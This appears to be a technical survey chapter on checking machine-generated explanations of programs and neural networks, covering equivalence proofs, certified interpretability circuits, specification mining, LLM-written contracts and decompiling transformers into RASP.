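Equivalence is undecidable in general, which means no algorithm can take any two programs and always determine whether they agree on every input. For any program P, we can write a second program that receives a number n, runs P for n steps, and returns 1 if P has finished and 0 if it hasn't. This second program agrees with one that always returns 0 exactly when P never finishes. An algorithm that decided equivalence would therefore also determine whether any program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

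Loops and recursion are the obstacle to proving that two programs agree on every input in a stated domain. *Faultless* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2026) sorts the existing ways of handling them into four groups. Some methods match each iteration of one loop with an iteration of the other. Some check only a fixed number of iterations. Some rely on extra information from an engineer, a recorded run or a compiler. Others use heuristics that suit particular kinds of program.

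Suppose an old program and its replacement both add up the premiums on a customer's policies. A check limited to ten iterations proves agreement only for customers with up to ten policies. Matching the two loops iteration by iteration can prove it for any number. The engineer shows that the two totals are equal before the loops start, and that if they are equal before an iteration, they are still equal after it. By induction, the totals are equal however many policies there are. But this argument fails if the replacement processes policies two at a time, even though its totals are right.

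Translation validation checks that one compiled program behaves the same as its source, which is easier than proving that the compiler always preserves behaviour. Since both versions should implement the same algorithm, their loops usually correspond. Alive2, a checker for the LLVM compiler, unrolls loops a limited number of times, so it can miss faulty optimisations, but it still catches many.

### Checking code from neural decompilers

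A decompiler turns a binary back into source code. Conventional decompilers follow fixed rules, and their output is hard to read but mostly faithful. Neural decompilers are language models that predict what the source probably looked like, including sensible names and types. Their output is a machine-written explanation in the form of code, and it can contain mistakes. Faultless, a tool by Dramko and colleagues, tries to prove that a neural decompiler's version of a function matches the conventional decompiler's version.

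The tool uses a form of symbolic execution. When a branch splits the run into two paths, the tool merges them as soon as they reach the same code, which keeps the number of paths from multiplying. It represents a loop by a single arbitrary iteration and tries to prove the loops equal by induction. It approves a pair of functions only if it can show that they return the same value, leave the same data in memory and make matching calls under the same conditions. It analyzes only one function at a time, so it treats any other function the code calls as an unknown.

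Dramko and colleagues designed Faultless to ignore some differences between functions, so functions it reports as equivalent may still behave differently. It treats a function that prints "a" and then "b" as equivalent to one that prints "b" and then "a", because it can't determine which calls have side effects and a strict rule about order would reject too many good translations. It can also treat integers as unlimited in size, which hides overflow errors.

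In one experiment, the researchers compared 1,565 C functions with their conventionally decompiled versions, which should nearly all be equivalent. For code compiled without optimisation, Faultless proved 51.4% of the pairs equivalent, failed to prove 31.6% and crashed on the rest. An earlier tool from the same team proved at most 7.0%. For optimised code, Faultless proved 43% to 45%. The researchers examined 30 of the unproved pairs by hand. Software bugs, unsupported features and data problems explained 17, and basic limits of the method explained 9. The decompiler had changed the function's behaviour in only 4, so a failed proof is weak evidence of an error.

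A second experiment used 881 functions that came with tests, along with a neural decompiler's versions of them. Excluding 199 crashes, Faultless agreed with the tests 87.2% of the time. It wrongly approved five functions, which is just under 1% of its 531 approvals but about 7% of the 75 faulty functions it processed without crashing. Four of these false proofs came from an error in Faultless itself. It can miss a loop's writes to a linked list, so it approves a function that sets every item to 1 as equivalent to one that sets every item to 0.

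Dramko and colleagues also used Faultless to correct GPT-5.5. When a proof failed, they told the model why and let it try again, up to three times. On unoptimised code, the share of GPT-5.5's functions that Faultless could prove equal to the decompiled code rose from 73.5% to 92.1%. The share it could prove equal to the original source rose only from 55.9% to 58.2%. The model fixed some real mistakes, including a missing function call, but it often copied the decompiled code, for example by replacing a readable field name with a raw memory offset. An exact copy of the decompiled code would pass any equivalence check against it without explaining anything, so a separate check is needed to measure whether the new version is easier to understand.

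### Certifying a circuit over a region of inputs

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the same construction for neural networks. They stack a network and one of its circuits on a shared input and fix the components outside the circuit at zero. A verifier then has to show that the two outputs never differ by more than a tolerance δ:

```
for every input z within ε of a sample input x:
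    |circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ
```

For an image, "within ε" means that no pixel value changes by more than ε. The images within ε form a continuous region, so no finite sample can cover it.

To find a circuit, the researchers start with the whole network and try removing one component at a time. They keep a removal only if the verifier certifies that the remaining circuit is still within the tolerance. For comparison, they ran the same search but checked each removal only on the sample images themselves. The four networks recognise objects (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) or traffic signs (GTSRB), or help steer a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). Each circuit covers the regions around just three images. The table gives average sizes.

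| Network | Components | Size when checked on samples | Share of those that hold across the region | Certified size | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

More than half of the circuits that passed on the samples failed on some nearby input. The certified circuits agree with the network on every input in the stated domain by construction, and they needed only one to three extra components on average.

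As the input region widens, the certified circuits soon include almost the whole network. Such circuits are easy to certify, but they are poor explanations because they do little to narrow down which components matter. When Hadad and colleagues raised the allowed pixel change for MNIST from 0.01 to 0.05, the average certified circuit grew to 28.8 of the 31 neurons. For TaxiNet, doubling the allowed change from 0.005 to 0.01 left 7.9 of the 8 components in the circuit.

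Tightening the tolerance δ from 2 to 0.5 also increased the average MNIST circuit from 15.8 to 22.0 neurons. The tolerance applies only to the network's raw score for the correct digit, so a certified circuit could still choose a different digit if that digit's score rose enough. In a separate test, the researchers required the correct digit to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up. Those certified circuits averaged 12.0 neurons.

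A second kind of certificate addresses the problem Miller and colleagues found, that a circuit's score depends on the values that replace the rest of the network. Hadad's team let the components outside the circuit take any values they could have on inputs in a chosen region. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found using zeros or averages as replacements stayed within the tolerance, depending on the network and the replacement, compared with all certified circuits of similar size. These percentages exclude checks that timed out, which were 31% of the total for CIFAR-10.

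### Four meanings of a minimal circuit

Researchers generally prefer small circuits, but "minimal" can have several meanings. Hadad and colleagues illustrate four with a toy network that has two true-or-false inputs, A and B, and six components:

```
v1 = B
v2 = v3 = A
v4 = v5 = A xor B
v6 = false
output = v1 xor v2 xor v3 xor v4 xor v5 xor v6 = B
```

The duplicates cancel, so the network simply returns B. Each circuit in the table also returns B on every input.

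| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is essential | v1 to v5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the circuit | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks the circuit | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No circuit with fewer components works | v1 |

In the circuit v1, v2, v3, an engineer can remove v2 and v3 together but can't remove either one alone. In the circuit v2, v4, the engineer can't remove anything, even though v1 does the same job by itself.

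A search that removes one component at a time can stop at a circuit with unnecessary parts. Hadad and colleagues prove that if adding components never breaks a working circuit, one pass is enough to reach a subset-minimal circuit, meaning that no smaller subset of its components would work. Ordinary sampled scores don't guarantee that adding components is safe, but certifying inputs and replacement values together does, if the regions they cover meet certain conditions. Finding a cardinally minimal circuit, one with the fewest components possible, takes much more computation.

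The toy network also has two exact explanations that share no components, v1 alone and v2 together with v4. Proving that a circuit matches a network therefore doesn't show that it is the only explanation. Méloux and colleagues found the same problem with interventions.

### A verified circuit in a rebuilt language model

Networks with 8 to 72 components are far smaller than a language model. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) worked with a model the size of GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. One task was to close a quotation with the same type of mark that opened it, single or double. The other was to choose between a square and a curly closing bracket. Both tasks require the model to find the opening symbol and copy its type.

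Somani first looked for circuits that already existed in the model. A quotation circuit with 17 connections was right on 511 of 512 new prompts. Successive bracket circuits were right on 247 and then 255 of 256 prompts. A later bracket circuit got all 512 new prompts right, but it needed 340 connections and all 144 heads, so it did little to locate the behaviour. Since the two tasks are so alike, the difference between their circuits probably comes from how this model distributes the work across its parts.

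Even with a small circuit, ordinary attention involves products of unknowns that make a proof impractical at this scale. Somani therefore changed the model:

1. The model used versions of attention and of the neurons' activation function that consist of straight-line pieces, which solvers handle well.
2. Further training made it possible to remove all 25 steps that rescale the activations, at almost no cost in the model's loss.
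3. Short programs replaced the attention patterns of two heads. They select tokens by their identity and position.
4. A final round of training adjusted only the weights that belong to the program heads. Everything else stayed frozen.

Freezing the rest of the model was important. When Somani had retrained the whole model, it still gave the right answers after he removed the programs.

The resulting quotation circuit has three connections, which run from the input embeddings to the first layer's neurons, from those neurons to one program head, and from that head to the output. Somani verified on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts that the circuit always chooses the same mark as a simple reference program, and that irrelevant changes to the text don't alter its choice. Deleting any one connection changes the choice on 640 prompts.

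A computer could establish all of this by running the circuit on the 1,280 prompts, as Somani acknowledges. The fourth property does need a proof, because it covers infinitely many cases. It states that the choice stays the same if every number in the final activation vector changes by up to 0.01. The circuit's preference for the right mark is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights w, so the largest safe change is:

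```
safe change = (score of right mark − score of wrong mark) / Σ|w|
```

If the right mark leads by 3 points and the absolute weights add up to 200, no change smaller than 0.015 can reverse the choice. The lowest such limit across the 1,280 prompts was 0.01515. The full verification took 67 seconds.

### What the proof means for the original model

None of this proves that the original model closes quotations in the same way, because Somani replaced the parts that the explanation describes. When both heads that the programs later replaced were removed from the original model, it still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts (98%), so it already had another route that didn't need them. Anyone who took the three-connection circuit as an explanation of the original model would wrongly conclude that it needed the head to choose the right mark.

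The rebuilt model still contains the backup route. The proof shows that the three connections are enough on their own and that each is necessary within that small circuit, but not that the whole model depends on them.

Extending the proof to the original model would require proving that the original and rebuilt models agree, and that proof would have to deal with the attention calculations that the rebuild avoided. Similarly, if the insurer rewrote the premium calculation in a simpler language and proved that the new version applies the cap, it would still have to compare the two programs to learn whether the COBOL program does.

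Somani states these limits explicitly. The proof covers only the listed prompts, and a solver found an input outside the list on which the circuit fails. The proof also compares only the two quotation marks, so the model might prefer another word to either of them. Finally, the proof uses exact fractions, whereas a running model rounds its numbers. The largest difference Somani measured between the exact and rounded scores was about 0.00000001, which is reassuring but not part of the proof.

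A counterexample found on an imitation of a circuit carries over to the original more easily than a proof does. In another experiment, Somani left the original circuit unchanged, trained a small network to imitate it, and used a solver to compare the imitation with a proposed program. The program had matched all the examples used to choose it, but the solver found a three-token input (an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark) on which the program chose a double quotation mark and the imitation chose a single one. The original circuit also chose a single quotation mark, which refuted the program as an explanation of that circuit. If the solver had found no difference, the result would have applied to the original only as far as the imitation matched it.

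### Guarantees about a model's own weights

A proof can apply directly to a trained model if it makes a weaker claim. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Their explanation was that the attention head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number it attends to.

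Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations and gives its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across 151 models. A proof that used part of the explanation took about 2^25 operations, some four million times fewer, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.3%. Proofs that used more of the explanation took about 2^21 operations, and the best of these guaranteed at least 70.2%.

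The guaranteed accuracy is lower than the true accuracy because a proof has to allow for the worst case wherever the explanation leaves something out. The gap between them therefore gives some indication of how much is missing. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of the same kind that required the same amount of computation, models that fitted the explanation more closely received better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using this method to grade explanations in general, measuring accuracy by the guarantee and simplicity by the amount of computation the proof requires.

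Small errors are the main obstacle to using it on larger models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) bounds them layer by layer, where K is the most that a layer can magnify an error:

```
error after layer n ≤ K × (error after layer n−1) + new error in layer n
```

If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound after ten layers is about 10. Most of the errors may cancel in practice, but a proof can't assume that without justification.

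Researchers also had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how to derive a proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that represents several layers with one set of features. So far, the resulting guarantees are informative only within a single layer's neurons. For a whole model they are too weak to be useful, even for a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. One source of error is that several features usually act on the same neuron, with the strongest contributing about 30% of the total. The researchers raised the strongest feature's share to 60% by changing how they trained the crosscoder, with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the activations. This should make tighter proofs possible.

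### Proofs for texts of any length

In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) prove agreement on texts of every length. They work with C-RASP, a small language whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. Earlier theory and experiments link C-RASP closely to what transformers can learn.

A C-RASP program for balanced brackets counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position in a text. It accepts the text if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the totals are equal at the end. An explanation that mentions only the totals would wrongly imply that the program accepts "][".

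Jiang and colleagues translate two C-RASP programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control systems, and connect them to the same input. A verification tool called Kind2 then searches for a text that one program accepts and the other rejects, and returns it if it finds one. C-RASP is simple, but equivalence between C-RASP programs is undecidable, so Kind2 can't always reach an answer.

The researchers used these checks to search for smaller programs equivalent to a given one, adding each counterexample to the examples that guided the search. The search succeeded within five minutes for 15 of 18 formal languages. For balanced brackets, a search guided only by labelled examples had produced a program that was 99.5% accurate on new texts. With equivalence checks, the search took 21 rounds and produced a program that was correct for every text. But these programs came from a search, not from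 a trained transformer. To apply the method to a real network, researchers would first have to recover a program from it and show that the program is faithful to the network.

### The words attached to a proof

A solver compares formulas but doesn't check the prose that accompanies them. Suppose an engineer proves that the corrected explanation agrees with the premium program on every allowed input. The proof still holds if the prose calls an annual premium monthly or gives the wrong reason for the cap.

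Interpretability researchers face the same problem when they describe the parts of a certified circuit. Hadad and colleagues' certified circuit for a picture of a bird includes a filter that the circuit from the sampled search lacks. The filter responds strongly in the part of the picture where most of the disturbance lies, and Hadad and colleagues suggest it may help stabilise the signal there. The certificate covers the circuit's output but not this explanation of the filter, which would have to be tested with an intervention.

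Function names can be misleading too. Because neural decompilers invent names, Faultless requires only that each function name in one version corresponds to exactly one in the other. A decompiler could give the name "save_backup" to a function that deletes files, and Faultless would still accept the code that calls it, as long as the decompiler used the name consistently.

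## Inferring specifications from observed behaviour

A solver can prove that the premium program obeys a rule, but it must first be given the rule. If nobody has written one down, software can infer rules from the program's code or recorded runs. Engineers call this specification mining. A mined rule is itself a machine-generated explanation and can be wrong. It is sound if every run of the program obeys it. A set of rules is complete if it rejects every program that behaves differently from the original.

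### Rules that no recorded run breaks

Daikon is a tool that mines rules about a program's values. Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*, explain how it works. It records the variables whenever the program enters or leaves a procedure, then takes three steps:

1. It makes candidate rules by inserting the recorded variables into 75 templates, such as "x is never zero", "x ≤ y" and "y = ax + b".
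2. It discards every candidate that a recorded run violates.
3. For each remaining candidate, it calculates how likely the pattern would be to appear by chance in random data. It reports the rule only if this probability is below a limit that the user sets.

Users can add templates. Suppose an engineer adds one for multiplication and runs Daikon on four premium records, none of which reaches the cap:

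| BASE-RATE | RISK-FACTOR | PREMIUM |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.5 | 3,000 |
| 1,200 | 1.0 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 1.2 | 3,600 |
| 800 | 2.5 | 2,000 |

The first record fits the rule that the premium is 1.5 times the base rate, but the second record breaks it. The following candidates survive all four records:

```
PREMIUM = BASE-RATE × RISK-FACTOR
PREMIUM ≥ BASE-RATE
PREMIUM ≤ 3,600
```

All three are false for the program as a whole. The chance test would probably remove the second and third, because four records are too few to support them. For comparison, a variable that takes one of ten values at random has a 66% chance of avoiding zero in four records, and that chance falls below 1% only at 44 records.

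The chance test can't remove the multiplication rule. Four exact matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence, and these occurred because the rule holds for every policy below the cap. Ten thousand more records of policies below the cap would only make the false rule look more certain.

Even a false rule can be useful if it reveals a gap in the records. An engineer who sees "PREMIUM ≤ 3,600" learns that the records contain no larger premium. Ernst and colleagues give a similar example, in which Daikon reported that a program's stack never contained an empty item, but only because the tests never put one there.

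Now suppose the engineer adds a policy with a base rate of 4,000, a risk factor of 1.5 and a premium of 5,000. This record breaks the multiplication rule. The remaining rules might be that the premium is at most 5,000 and at most the product. Both are sound but far from complete, because a program that always charged nothing would also satisfy them. To describe the cap exactly, Daikon would have to split the records by whether the product exceeds 5,000. It can infer such conditional rules, but the condition has to come from a built-in list, the user or another tool, so the engineer may have to suspect the cap before Daikon can describe it.

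Gabel and Su, in *Testing Mined Specifications*, point out that generalising from examples is unsound and that mining tools often infer false specifications. A solver can detect these, as it did with the explanation without the cap. When Ernst's team passed Daikon's rules for Java programs to a static checker, the checker could prove more than 95% of them. Daikon's rules also included over 90% of those the verification needed. Both figures would probably be lower for a program with poor tests.

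### Rules about the order of events

Some rules concern the order of events. *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) describes a miner that records the calls programs make to a library and summarises them as a state machine, a set of states connected by labelled arrows. For network connections, the machine requires a program to create a socket, bind it to an address, start listening, accept connections and then close the socket. The miner estimates how often programs follow each arrow and removes the rare ones, so that an occasional mistake doesn't become part of the rule.

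Dana Angluin's 1987 L\* algorithm generates its own inputs instead of relying on recordings. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* define the two types of query it uses. A membership query tests whether the system accepts a particular sequence. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed state machine is correct and, if it isn't, returns a sequence on which it fails.

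Suppose an old program locks an account after two wrong passwords in a row. L\* can ask whether the account is still open after any sequence of right (R) and wrong (W) passwords:

1. It asks about the empty sequence, R and W. The account is open each time, so L\* proposes a machine with a single state, in which the account is always open.
2. An equivalence query returns the counterexample WW, after which the account is locked.
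3. L\* looks for two histories that it wrongly treated as the same. With no earlier attempts, one W leaves the account open. After an earlier W, another W locks it. The two histories must therefore lead to different states.
4. It asks where each event leads from each state. The account stays open after WRW, so a right password resets the count. It stays locked after WWR.
5. L\* proposes a machine with three states (no recent wrong password, one wrong password, and locked), and an equivalence query confirms it.

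The number of questions grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the counterexamples. Being able to choose the questions matters because finding the smallest machine that fits a fixed set of examples is NP-hard, as *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) notes.

Running the program answers a membership query, but nobody can answer an equivalence query about an undocumented program. Engineers can use random tests instead, but these may miss rare behaviour. If the program locked an account only after 20 wrong passwords in a row, L\* would probably produce a machine that never locks the account.

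### Contracts written by language models

A language model can propose rules that fit no template. Researchers usually ask it for a contract, which consists of a precondition (the inputs a function accepts) and a postcondition (what it guarantees about the result). In *Beyond Postconditions* (October 2025), Richter and Wehrheim had three models write contracts for 164 short Python functions. The models saw each function's name, arguments and documentation, but not its code.

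A verification tool then checked each contract against a correct version of the function. It looked for an input that the contract wrongly allowed, or a valid input on which the correct function broke the postcondition. Richter and Wehrheim counted a contract as sound if the tool found neither within 60 seconds, which is weaker than a proof. They ran the same check on postconditions that the models wrote without a precondition.

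| Model | Postcondition only: passed tests | Postcondition only: passed verifier | Full contract: passed tests | Full contract: passed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 13.0% | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4o | 75.9% | 13.4% | 80.5% | 72.8% |
| CodeQwen 2.5 | 59.1% | 11.5% | 73.6% | 66.7% |

Most of the postconditions failed the verifier because they didn't exclude invalid inputs. One function returns the largest prime factor of a number and assumes that the number is greater than 1 and not itself prime. The postcondition omitted that assumption, so the verifier reported an error for the number 1. The tests used only valid inputs, so they couldn't reveal the missing precondition.

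Many sound contracts were also too weak. Only 30% of GPT-5's contracts passed the verifier and also let it reject every faulty version of the function that the researchers tried. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) tested 24 models on 40 new tasks of this kind, and no model solved them all. Adding automatically generated tests exposed wrong answers that had passed the hand-written tests.

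A contract is harder to prove when a program manages its own memory. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked models to annotate C functions so that VeriFast, a verification tool, could prove their contracts. Such proofs need many annotations; a 16-line function that adds an item to the end of a list needs 34 lines of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o each annotated 303 functions three times, with the intended behaviour stated in a different form each time, producing 2,727 outputs.

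The contracts preserved the intended behaviour in about 92% of the outputs (87% were equivalent to the original and 5% were stricter), but VeriFast could verify only 31.4%. Every input already stated the intended behaviour, and two of the three input forms included a formal contract, so the 92% doesn't measure how well the models infer behaviour. When the input described the behaviour only in prose, 83% of contracts preserved it and VeriFast verified 24.6% of the outputs. The reviewers who judged the contracts had only fair agreement before resolving their differences (a Cohen's kappa of 0.38), partly because the prose was ambiguous.

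The contracts that failed verification were not necessarily false. Fan and colleagues repaired a sample of 354 failed outputs by hand and attributed 94% of the errors to the models' poor knowledge of the verifier. For instance, a model might omit the command that makes VeriFast expand a definition.

A successful proof can also be misleading, because it might apply to a different program. In 9% of the outputs, the model had changed what the source code did or introduced a compilation error. All three models are old, and current ones would probably produce more proofs, but an engineer would still have to check that each proof uses the intended code and contract.

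### Rules that record a bug

Suppose a programmer meant to cap the premium at 5,000 but typed 500. Daikon could report that the premium never exceeds 500, and a solver would prove it. The rule describes the program correctly, but it is no evidence that the program is right, because the rule and the code contain the same mistake. Richter and Wehrheim criticise two earlier language-model tools, AutoSpec and SpecGen, for this reason. Both tools revise a specification until it agrees with the code, so the final specification can't expose a bug in the code.

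To find the bug, an engineer needs information from outside the code, such as its documentation. Richter and Wehrheim found a square root function whose documentation specified an error smaller than a given limit, but the code also allowed an error equal to the limit. It returned 1.5 for an input of 2 and a limit of 0.25, and the square of 1.5 is 2.25, which differs from 2 by exactly the limit. The verifier could detect the mismatch because the contract came from the documentation. A developer still had to decide whether to correct the documentation or the code.

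Other parts of the program can also provide evidence. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Model Checking*, warn that a contract inferred from a function's body alone can mistake an error for intended behaviour. Their system therefore also reads the code that calls the function. In their example, a function reads four bytes of memory without checking that four are available:

1. A language model proposes the precondition that the memory address is not null.
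2. A model checker finds a counterexample in which fewer than four bytes are available.
3. The system finds that the function's callers always check the length first, so the counterexample can't occur within the program.
4. The language model tightens the precondition to require four readable bytes, and the checker confirms that the function is then safe.

Similarly, if the insurer's billing program rejects premiums above 5,000, the cap of 500 is probably a mistake. But callers can contain the same mistake, and checking internal callers doesn't cover outside programs that use the same function.

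Ammons and colleagues built a miner that infers specifications from what most programs do. Their project page, *Specification Mining*, states the principle as "Common behavior is correct behavior." They tested the miner on 17 programs that use the copy-and-paste mechanism of the X11 windowing system. The X11 manual requires a program that takes control of the selected text to supply the time of the event that prompted it to do so. Several of the recorded runs broke this rule, and the miner couldn't discover it from all the programs together.

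The researchers then added the programs one at a time, and an expert examined each run that didn't fit the current rule. The resulting state machine matched the manual closely. The process also exposed bugs in two programs and harmless violations in three others. A company with a single premium program has no majority of programs to compare it with.

### Neuron labels as mined rules

GPT-4 labelled neurons in GPT-2 XL using the texts that activated each neuron most. A label made this way is also a rule mined from recorded runs, so it depends on which texts the researchers recorded. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues demonstrated this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) by studying BERT with four collections of text.

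The sentences that most strongly activated BERT's neuron 221 had a different theme in each of three text collections. In Quora questions they were about the meaning of songs, in Wikipedia passages about events on particular dates, and in novels about someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who used only one collection would have had no reason to doubt the label they inferred from it.

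Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets that strongly activated a neuron, compared with 4 of 29 random sets. Like Daikon's chance test, this comparison makes coincidence an unlikely explanation. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections, so most patterns didn't carry over from one collection to another.

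The annotators also found patterns in 27 of 33 sets of sentences chosen using random directions in the activations, about the same rate as for neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the way BERT gives similar sentences similar activations and places each collection of sentences in its own region. The sentences furthest in any direction are therefore likely to resemble one another, even if the direction represents nothing. A clear pattern among the sentences that most strongly activate a neuron is thus weak evidence that the neuron represents that pattern.

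A neuron's strongest activations in one collection of examples may be weak compared with those in another. When the researchers compared pairs of collections, the ranges of the ten highest activations did not overlap in 62% of cases. In those cases, a label based on the collection with weaker activations describes only the lower part of the neuron's range, just as the multiplication rule describes only premiums below the cap.

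Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing labels on several text collections. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used a more varied collection, the Pile, to study neurons that predict particular words. The strongest examples for each neuron came from at least two parts of the Pile, which makes a consistent pattern among them more meaningful. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron activated most strongly in only one kind of text.

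Collecting the examples that activate a neuron most strongly also omits Daikon's second step, looking for violations. A researcher who labels neuron 221 "questions about songs" still has to check whether other questions about songs activate it.

### Extracting state machines from recurrent networks

L\* chooses its own inputs, so it doesn't depend on a fixed collection of text. It suits recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update an internal state, a vector of numbers. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) applied it to networks that accept or reject sequences.

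Running the network answers L\*'s membership queries. To approximate the equivalence queries, Weiss and colleagues built a second, rougher state machine from the network's internal states:

1. They start by treating all internal states as a single region.
2. They follow L\*'s proposed machine and the rough machine side by side until the two conflict.
3. They run the network on the sequences involved. If L\*'s machine is wrong, L\* receives a counterexample. If the rough machine is wrong, they split one of its regions in two.
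4. They repeat this until the two machines agree or the process reaches a limit on time or size.

Every counterexample is genuine because it is checked against the network. But even if the two machines agree, both may still differ from the network. For some networks, the process can take a long time and produce a machine with more than 30,000 states, which no one could easily read.

The method still identified some networks that had classified all their training and test sequences correctly without learning the intended rule, by using L\* to produce sequences that they got wrong. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* extends the approach to transformers, which have since largely replaced recurrent networks for language. However, answering equivalence queries about a network remains intractable in general.

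### Decompiling small transformers

A transformer doesn't pass a single state from one symbol to the next, so a state machine may be an awkward description of how it works. RASP is a family of small programming languages whose operations resemble a transformer's. It includes C-RASP, which Jiang and colleagues used for their equivalence proofs. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (February 2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues extracted programs from trained transformers.

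The researchers first translate the whole transformer into a RASP program. The translation is exact if the model's rescaling steps can be replaced with linear ones. The program is usually far too long to read, because it has separate variables for every path that information can take through the layers. They then remove lines that make little difference to the output and replace the learned tables of numbers with simple rules, such as "the same token", where the rules work equally well.

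For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a text, the first program had 16,201,616 lines. The simplified one had three, which in plain words are:

```
counts     = share of each character in the text
scores     = counts
prediction = character with the highest score
```

A one-layer model for the same task started with 56 lines and also ended with three. A program for sorting numbers follows each number it outputs with the smallest larger number in the input. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, the model starts with 4, then outputs 9, 10 and 15.

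Different programs can perform the same task. Huang and colleagues extracted two algorithms for copying texts in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats. One stores combinations of three symbols, and the other uses only attention.

The researchers trained models on short inputs, of up to about 50 tokens, and tested whether they also worked on inputs of 51 to 150. Decompilation succeeded only for models that did:

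| Kind of task | Worked on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Failed on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, such as copying and sorting | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

This supports an earlier conjecture that transformers handle longer inputs when they have learned a short RASP program. Huang and colleagues suggest that the other models may rely on heuristics for which no short program exists. But a failed decompilation doesn't prove that no such program exists, because the method can miss one. The method recovered programs for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 levels deep, but failed for 3 levels because the rescaling steps couldn't be made linear.

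Huang and colleagues treated a decompilation as successful if the program's predictions matched the model's at every position that counted in training, on at least 90% of random inputs. This test is strict for long inputs, but a program could omit a rule that affects one input in 1,000 and still pass easily.

This success may not extend to large language models. Each of the small models learned one formal task with a small set of symbols, whereas a language model learns grammar, facts and many tasks together. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a simple RASP program could describe all of that. The method also applies only to models that represent positions the way GPT-2 does, which most current models don't. For a vocabulary of 50,000, a table that compares every token with every other has 2.5 billion entries, too many for a person to read unless a simple rule replaces the table.

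A language model may contain short programs for particular tasks. Researchers have found induction heads in real language models, and these work in essentially the same way as the program Huang and colleagues extracted for copying texts without repeated symbols. Nobody has yet shown that their method can recover such a program from a large model, which would require separating the program from everything else the model does.

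## Rebuilding the original from its explanation

A true explanation can leave out most of what a program does. A round trip tests for this by rebuilding the program from its explanation alone and comparing the result with the original. If a language model describes the insurer's program without mentioning the cap, a second model given only the description will probably write a program without one. The two programs will then give different results for any policy that reaches the cap.

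### Round-trip correctness

*Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024) uses round trips to compare language models without paying people to write test questions. A model describes a few lines of code in at most 128 characters. The researchers replace those lines with the description, written as a comment, and ask the same model to write the missing code. They do this with three descriptions of each passage and count how often the rebuilt code passes the existing tests.

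The surrounding code can give the answer away. If a COBOL program prints "PREMIUM CAPPED AT 5000" a few lines later, a model may restore the cap whatever the description contains. Allamanis and colleagues therefore also try a comment with no information in it, "TODO: Implement.", and calculate the lift:

```
lift = pass rate with the description − pass rate with the empty comment
```

On HumanEval, a collection of short Python exercises, the best of seven models passed 40.2% of the time, a lift of 30.4 points over an empty comment, so it would have passed about 10% of the time with no description. The weakest passed 8.3% of the time with a lift of −0.2 points, so its descriptions didn't help. These models are long out of date, but the empty comment is still a good control for any round trip, just as deleting an attention head is a control for testing whether a replacement program restores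 any of the lost performance.

### Rebuilding a repository from its specification

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reading Code to Reading Spec*, rebuilt three whole Python projects. In their system, PROOF, a language model fills in a form for every function. The form covers what the function does, its inputs and outputs, the other functions it calls, the data it changes and the errors it handles. The model, Claude 5 Sonnet, then writes the project again from the forms without access to the source. The score ignores any test that the original already fails:

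```
fidelity = tests that both versions pass / tests that the original passes
```

| Project | Lines | Tests | First attempt | After one repair | After two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flask | 9,502 | 491 | 84.9% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Seaborn | 29,224 | 2,381 | 83.5% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Pytest | 37,770 | 4,224 | 0% | 91.2% | 96.8% |

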